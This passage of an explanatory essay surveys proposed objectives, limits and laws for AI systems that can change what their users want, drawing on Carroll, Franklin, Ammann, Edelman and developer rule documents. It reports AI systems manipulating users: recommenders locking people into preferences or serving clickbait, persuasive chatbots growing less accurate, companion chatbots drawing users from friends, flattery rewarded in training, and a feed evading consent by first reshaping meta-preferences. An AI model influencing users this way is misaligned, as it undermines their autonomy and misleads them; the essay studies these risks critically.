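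The ratings may also reflect that people like to defer, which isn't always a mistake. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her boyfriend might otherwise have asked her sister, who might also have called him toxic. The transcripts don't record what she valued beforehand, what she would have done without the chatbot, or whether she was glad a year later. Like the patients with a pre-marked form, she may have had no settled preference until she asked.

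A few users came back and said they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. "It wasn't me," one wrote. She could still compare the message with her own values. If the conversations had changed those values too, she probably would not have regretted sending it, and the company would have counted her as satisfied.

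## What rules could govern an AI system that influences its users' preferences?

The simplest rule would forbid a system to influence what its users want, but few useful systems could follow it. A good French tutor, for example, makes some students keener on French. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be a system's main benefit in education and therapy. The opposite rule, to serve whatever preferences people have today, leads to lock-in, as it did for Bob, whose system drew him back to conspiracy theories whenever he lost interest. A usable rule has to allow some influence and block the rest, and it can't decide which to allow by relying on users' approval if the influence itself produced that approval.

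### Five ways to score Derek's assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users can change. Three of them score by what a person wants at each moment, at the start, or at the end, and each can go wrong for Bob. The other five are easier to compare using the case of Derek, a would-be poet whose AI assistant could motivate him to take up a life he would then hate. Without a push, he does nothing about his ambition. If he becomes a poet, each further step will score −10 by his new preferences.

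Write R(t, θ) for the score that a person in frame of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. One objective uses the preferences that Derek would have developed without the system:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | doing nothing) · R(t, θ)

This lets people's preferences mature on their own instead of fixing them as they are, and the system will adapt to the changes. But if nobody had interfered, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the system pushes him into poetry. His later misery doesn't count against the push, because he would not have become miserable without it. Under this objective, the system also doesn't try to help people become wiser than they would have been anyway.

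A stricter version adds up Derek's satisfaction at each moment but forbids any departure from the path his preferences would have taken:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ R(t, θₜ), allowing only policies π for which P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing)

A system that must not change its users' preferences leaves Derek alone, because motivating him would change his. But almost anything the system does might change somebody's preferences, so it may have to do almost nothing.

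Engineers could instead make the system plan only one step ahead, choosing whatever maximises R(t, θₜ) at each step. Such an assistant pushes Derek into poetry, because it evaluates the push by his preferences at the time, when he is still ambitious.

The designer could also pick one privileged set of preferences, θ*, and score everything by it:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ R(t, θ*)

The assistant pushes Derek only if the designer picks ambitious Derek over unhappy Derek, so applying the formula just carries out a decision that somebody has already made. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that the privileged preferences should be the ones people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Franklin and colleagues object that a person may not want her choices governed by full information, calm and time to reflect. Some people feel that their true preferences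 emerge when they are emotional. So the designer must ask which conditions a person trusts before defining her ideal preferences.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, θ) for every reachable θ

EU(π, θ) is θ's expected total score for the whole policy. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the system must then look for something better. It picks a passing policy that no other passing policy can improve on for one version without being worse for another. Unhappy Derek would object to being made a poet, so the assistant leaves him alone.

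The table compares how four of the objectives apply to Derek's case and to three cases from the earlier discussion of influence incentives. It omits privileged preferences because, under that objective, the designer's choice decides every case.

| Rule | Derek | Bob, starting as his ordinary self | News site with trusting readers | Tired Diana and her AI trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score by the preferences people would have developed anyway | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone | Clickbait | Leave her on the sofa |
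| Forbid any departure from that path | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news | Leave her on the sofa |
| Plan one step ahead | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone | Clickbait | Leave her on the sofa |
| Allow only what every version prefers to inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news | Leave her on the sofa |

Clickbait wins in the top row because the system scores every headline by what readers would think of it if they still trusted the site, as they would have if the site had been honest. The system does this even after its real readers have stopped believing the headlines.

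Two of the rules avoid both the clickbait and Derek's misery, but only by choosing the default in all four cases. In the news case, the default is the honest news the site would have shown anyway, and in the other three it is to do nothing. A system that always chose the default would be safe but hardly worth building. Carroll and colleagues accept that their proposal is very conservative. They add that if a system has no action that every version of its users would welcome, its designers might ask whether to build it at all.

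The proposal also has a less obvious fault, which appears in the only one of Carroll and colleagues' five examples where it permits something other than the default. In that example, a man wants to drink more water, and the proposal lets the system make him worry about dehydration, although he ends up less satisfied than he began. It allows this because every version of him agrees that drinking two units a day is better than drinking one. But the versions compare only amounts of water, not whether he would rather be calm or anxious.

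A version of a person counts as "reachable" if any policy of the system could produce it, so a more persuasive system has more versions to satisfy and fewer permitted actions. This caution is sensible for a dangerous system, but it leads to some odd vetoes. If a fitness app could turn its user into someone who despises exercise, that hypothetical version's objection could block a reminder to go for a walk.

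### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of what caused a change in preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so a recommender has to learn its users' meta-preferences, or their preferences about what they want. They would ask the man with the water whether he wants to become more anxious.

Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Someone may also dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. A recommender that uses only click data can't distinguish a guilty pleasure from one the user is happy to have. People don't necessarily want to lose their guilty pleasures, so the system also needs information about what they would like to want in future. It can still fail them by changing their preferences against those wishes or by keeping them stuck with preferences they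 are trying to escape.

As a practical measure, they suggest that the system ask for consent. Before recommending something, it would predict how the recommendation would change the user and check that she was comfortable with that. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also tell users what preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred from a user's viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, and she says she doesn't, it should treat that viewing as an anomaly.

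Checking a conclusion like that would take little effort and seems clearly worth doing. Getting users' consent to being changed is harder, because this warning would have to predict how watching will change the viewer, while a film rating only has to describe the film. One video rarely changes anybody, so a warning on each would usually be false. A warning about the next six months of videos would need a forecast that nobody can make yet.

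It is also unclear how much weight a meta-preference should have. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who loves football may faintly wish he liked opera without wanting it to replace football.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could evade the scheme by changing users' meta-preferences first. A feed might persuade a viewer that it is good to have an obsession, then give her one with her full consent. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than the preferences they concern. For example, a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change both, and an AI companion that talks to her every day for years might too.

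Adding preferences about how meta-preferences may change only moves the problem up a level, as it did in Frankfurt's theory of the will. A more practical safeguard would be to record people's meta-preferences before they start using a system, keep the record where the system can't influence it, and make later changes take effect after a delay. The delay would slow down a manipulative feed, but it would also hold up people who had sincerely changed their minds, so it would have to be short enough for them to tolerate.

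### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's system maximises an estimate of the user's well-being within separate limits on how it may change her, rather than using one objective to handle every kind of change. They call these limits meta-preferences, which is confusing because the designer sets them and the user may never have heard of them.

The most distinctive limit is a budget for influence. Let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison, and let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences that a person can be expected to have at time t under the real system and under the baseline:

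Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within a budget B, and each Δ(t) at or below a cap δ.

Suppose a viewer's liking for cookery videos would stay at 3 out of 10 without the recommender, and the recommender raises it to 5, a gap of 2. If the cap is 3 and the budget is 20, with one step a month, the change is acceptable for ten months. In the eleventh month, the system goes over budget although nothing new has happened, because the formula counts the same gap again every month. To stay within the budget, the recommender would have to influence her further by moving her liking back towards 3 before then, even if she had become a happy cook.

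Kanwal and Tran also describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. It would therefore allow the recommender to move her three points overnight but forbid it to move her four points over ten years. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence altogether. A feed that was equally likely to make her fanatical about cookery or put her off it for good might score close to zero.

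Better formulas could probably repair these faults. For instance, a speed limit could compare this month's gap with last month's. Deciding how large the budget should be is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave that open, along with how to measure distance between preferences, and present the whole scheme as a sketch.

Kanwal and Tran's other limits cover some of what the budget misses. One forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences. It applies only to facts, not to moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which students' preferences about education changed once somebody corrected their mistaken theories of learning. The limit on factual errors would count against the political chatbots that became less accurate as they became more persuasive. It is probably the easiest to enforce, because outsiders can check a factual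 claim without knowing what the user thinks or feels.

Another limit requires that people not regret the whole course of events when they look back from the end. Bob's conversion would pass this test, so the limit has to be combined with the budget. A further limit requires the system to reduce conflict between a person's passing wants, goals and deeper values. But a system could reduce a dieter's inner conflict by ending his wish to lose weight, as the designer of satisfied foxes would. Finally, when the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open instead of committing her to its best guess. This seems right for big decisions, but someone who asks for help choosing a restaurant may not want every option kept open.

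Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A program someone uses for five minutes a year hardly needs a model of her changing values, but one that talks to her every evening does.

### Who chooses the comparison?

A budget of this kind depends on the baseline, as do rules that refer to "doing nothing". Ashton and Franklin find the random baseline in the 2022 recommender simulations promising in idea but lacking in execution, since nobody's tastes develop naturally from watching random videos. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education.

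These comparisons can give opposite results. A maths program that makes children enjoy algebra has a large influence compared with a blank screen, but it may have none compared with a good teacher. If a company's feed and its rival's both kept people up until three in the morning, the company could choose the rival's feed as the baseline and report that it had hardly influenced its users.

It may also be bad to protect the path a user would have followed without the system. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing against no intervention is inadequate when that path includes addiction, discrimination or violence. If a gambler would have kept gambling, an assistant that helps him stop uses up its budget, while one that suggests a quieter casino may not.

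Somebody therefore has to decide which paths deserve protection. Kanwal and Tran want that decision made openly so that others can examine it, but they don't say who should make it. A firm that earns money from the feed is an obvious candidate to exclude. A regulator or an independent panel would do better, if it published the baseline before seeing the results.

### Changes that people steer themselves

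Nora Ammann, whose work on value change several of these researchers cite, tries to avoid relying on a baseline. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) describes two opposite risks. An AI system may cause illegitimate changes in what people value, or it may prevent legitimate ones.

Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is good. Her provisional test is how far the person determines the process, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens until he hears it. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Only the man's change is legitimate by this test, although both people may end up with the same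 taste in music.

The test is attractive because it explains the difference without anyone having to judge jazz. It also fits Callard's student, who could drop out of her music class, and Sally, who couldn't interrupt the psychologists. In a third case, a recommender keeps showing someone jazz videos until he becomes obsessed. He never set out to love jazz, and the company wants his attention. But nobody drugged him, and he could have closed the app. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

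Unfortunately, most designers face that case. The test is still useful for comparing designs, because self-determination comes in degrees. A feed gives people more control if it shows them how their viewing has changed, lets them start afresh and stops when they ask.

The risk of preventing legitimate change gets less attention, perhaps because people don't complain about changes they never went through. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that measuring a value can narrow what people notice. When a school grades its pupils, for example, they attend to what the grades measure and may lose sight of curiosity, which makes them less likely to notice that the grades leave it out. An AI assistant that chose a man's hobbies to suit a fixed list of his values could have the same effect. It might find him an excellent chess club but keep him from discovering that he loves pottery.

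A strict version of the test would also rule out some changes that look wonderful, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful overnight. Someone who would press it thinks the result can sometimes matter more than the process. Excluding such changes is a minor drawback in a rule about software, because hardly any real proposal to change people is as certain to turn out well as that button.

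### The norms of a job

Bob's system and Diana's trainer have the same numbers, but one reason to judge them differently is that a personal trainer's job is to get people to be more active, while a news provider's job doesn't include converting its audience.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align an AI system with the norms of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. They expect many systems with different norms rather than one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

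Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for scoring people's preferences in narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip can usually say how much they would pay for more comfort. But people who rate a chatbot's reply are judging how good it is as a reply, not how good it would be for their lives. The researchers think it is a mistake to use such ratings to guide an assistant that someone will use for years, and propose guiding it by the ideal of a good assistant instead.

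Carroll and colleagues also consider aligning systems with what people would want if they were better informed. This helps when a preference changes because someone has learned something. It doesn't settle whether to encourage Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. A good human assistant might ask what he would be giving up, suggest an evening class, and see whether he wrote any poems. None of the five formulas would produce this advice, though people often give it. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh a person's past and future selves.

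The proposal works best where a role already exists. Tutors, doctors and librarians have had a long time to work out how far they may try to change the people they serve, but people haven't agreed on what a companion chatbot is for. Keeping users talking until midnight counts as good work if its maker calls it an entertainer rather than a friend. A company that chooses the role therefore also decides much of how the chatbot may influence its users, which is presumably why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to have a say.

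Norms can also be bad. For a long time, a good servant was expected to help preserve the social hierarchy, and a system trained on such norms would have done the same. Norms also change, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* assumes in its model of a whole population. A system with enough users could help change the norms that people then use to judge it.

### Telling growth from drift

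A rule that allows norms and values to change needs some way to distinguish improvement from decay. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that current systems can't do this because they store the wrong information. A ranking of options records that someone puts her career above her friends, but not whether she is ambitious or only afraid of her boss, and it doesn't distinguish an addiction from a vocation.

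One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it connects to other things she cares about. These models restrict the form of a value without dictating which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences. For example, a model might include only what someone considers part of living well and exclude things she wants only as a means, such as getting rich.

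In one project that Edelman and colleagues describe, interviewers spoke with people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. They asked what people would focus on when choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive. Asking for a preferred answer would have split people into the usual camps, and asking for principles would have produced slogans. Edelman and colleagues report that their approach filters out ideological slogans and uncovers the considerations behind people's choices.

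On this approach, a new value counts as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. It may also settle a conflict between values. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, and use that to decide when to be blunt and when to keep quiet. If a user's wish for "connection" has turned into four hours of scrolling a night, a system that models values this way could detect that the scrolling gives her very little of what she meant by connection.

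That would be a real improvement on counting clicks. It doesn't fully solve the problem that a change can make people approve of it, however, because somebody still has to judge whether the new value corrects an error. Converts to a cult can often explain fluently the mistake they used to make, and Bob the believer would say that he had stopped being naive. The test is safer if people with different values also find the explanation convincing. Edelman and colleagues mention justification to others as one test a value or norm might have to pass. They concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

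### What the law forbids

The European Union already regulates manipulative AI. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of its AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques used "in order to materially distort a person's behavior" in a way that causes physical or psychological harm.

The version the EU adopted in 2024 is broader. It covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it applies whether distorting someone's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. To be banned, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February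 2025.

Including effects was an important change, because a recommender can learn a manipulative tactic that nobody intended. But the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. This part of the Act probably wouldn't stop an AI system from flashing pictures of ice cream at a cinema audience, because buying an unwanted ice cream isn't a significant harm.

The more basic objection is that the Act protects what people do but not what they want. Suppose that over a year a companion chatbot leads a woman to prefer its company to her friends'. Each evening she may know all the relevant facts and still decide to stay in, because that is what she now prefers. A court could ask whether she would have made those decisions without the chatbot, and whether they harmed her, but the Act doesn't treat the change in her preferences as an injury in itself. Sunstein's comparison of manipulation with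 theft has a similar gap.

Legislators have some reason to regulate behaviour rather than preferences. Investigators can observe behaviour but not preferences, and a European law against changing people's preferences would also apply to novelists. Protecting behaviour also protects preferences to some extent, because a ban on tricking people into a habit may keep them from developing a taste for it.

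### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules are stricter about methods. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, it should take that as a warning sign. The constitution also accepts a user's reliance on Claude when she would endorse it on reflection.

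OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or hiding relevant facts. It also has a rule against flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting people's ties to the world outside the chat, which is directly relevant to the woman and her companion.

Both sets of rules focus more on how a model influences people than on what they end up wanting. This is reasonable because a model can check whether an argument is honest far more easily than it can work out who its user would have been without that argument. The warning about influence that Claude wouldn't want to disclose is close to Colburn's test for covert influence, and it would catch most of the tactics that the dishonest advisers used. It would be less effective at catching a warm manner, which nobody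 needs to hide. In one experiment, a warm manner made people keener on AI companionship within a month.

Edelman and colleagues object more generally that rules written in ordinary language, such as those in the Model Spec, don't determine how a model should interpret them or what it should do when they conflict. If a model has instructions to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, giving the answers would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do a bit of both. Developers who add "but be safe" after something goes wrong can't predict how the addition will combine with the other instructions.

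The complaint is fair, but it applies to most rules people live by, including the norms of a profession. When Alice orders a burger after telling her assistant to refuse such requests, the rules leave a lot to its judgement. Respect for her autonomy supports placing the order, while concern for her long-term welfare supports reminding her of what she said. A sensible assistant might remind her once and then order the burger. It might act differently if she had been fighting an eating disorder, or had told it to refuse on her doctor's advice.

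Rules for replies also don't govern how the model is trained. A developer can have a written rule against flattery and still train on ratings that reward it, as OpenAI may have done with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Checking individual replies wouldn't reveal a slow change in the user either, since every reply might be honest, kind and within the rules. To find out whether a model that obeys the rules still changes what people want, researchers would have to track its users and similar non-users for months, then compare what the two groups want after the users stop using it.
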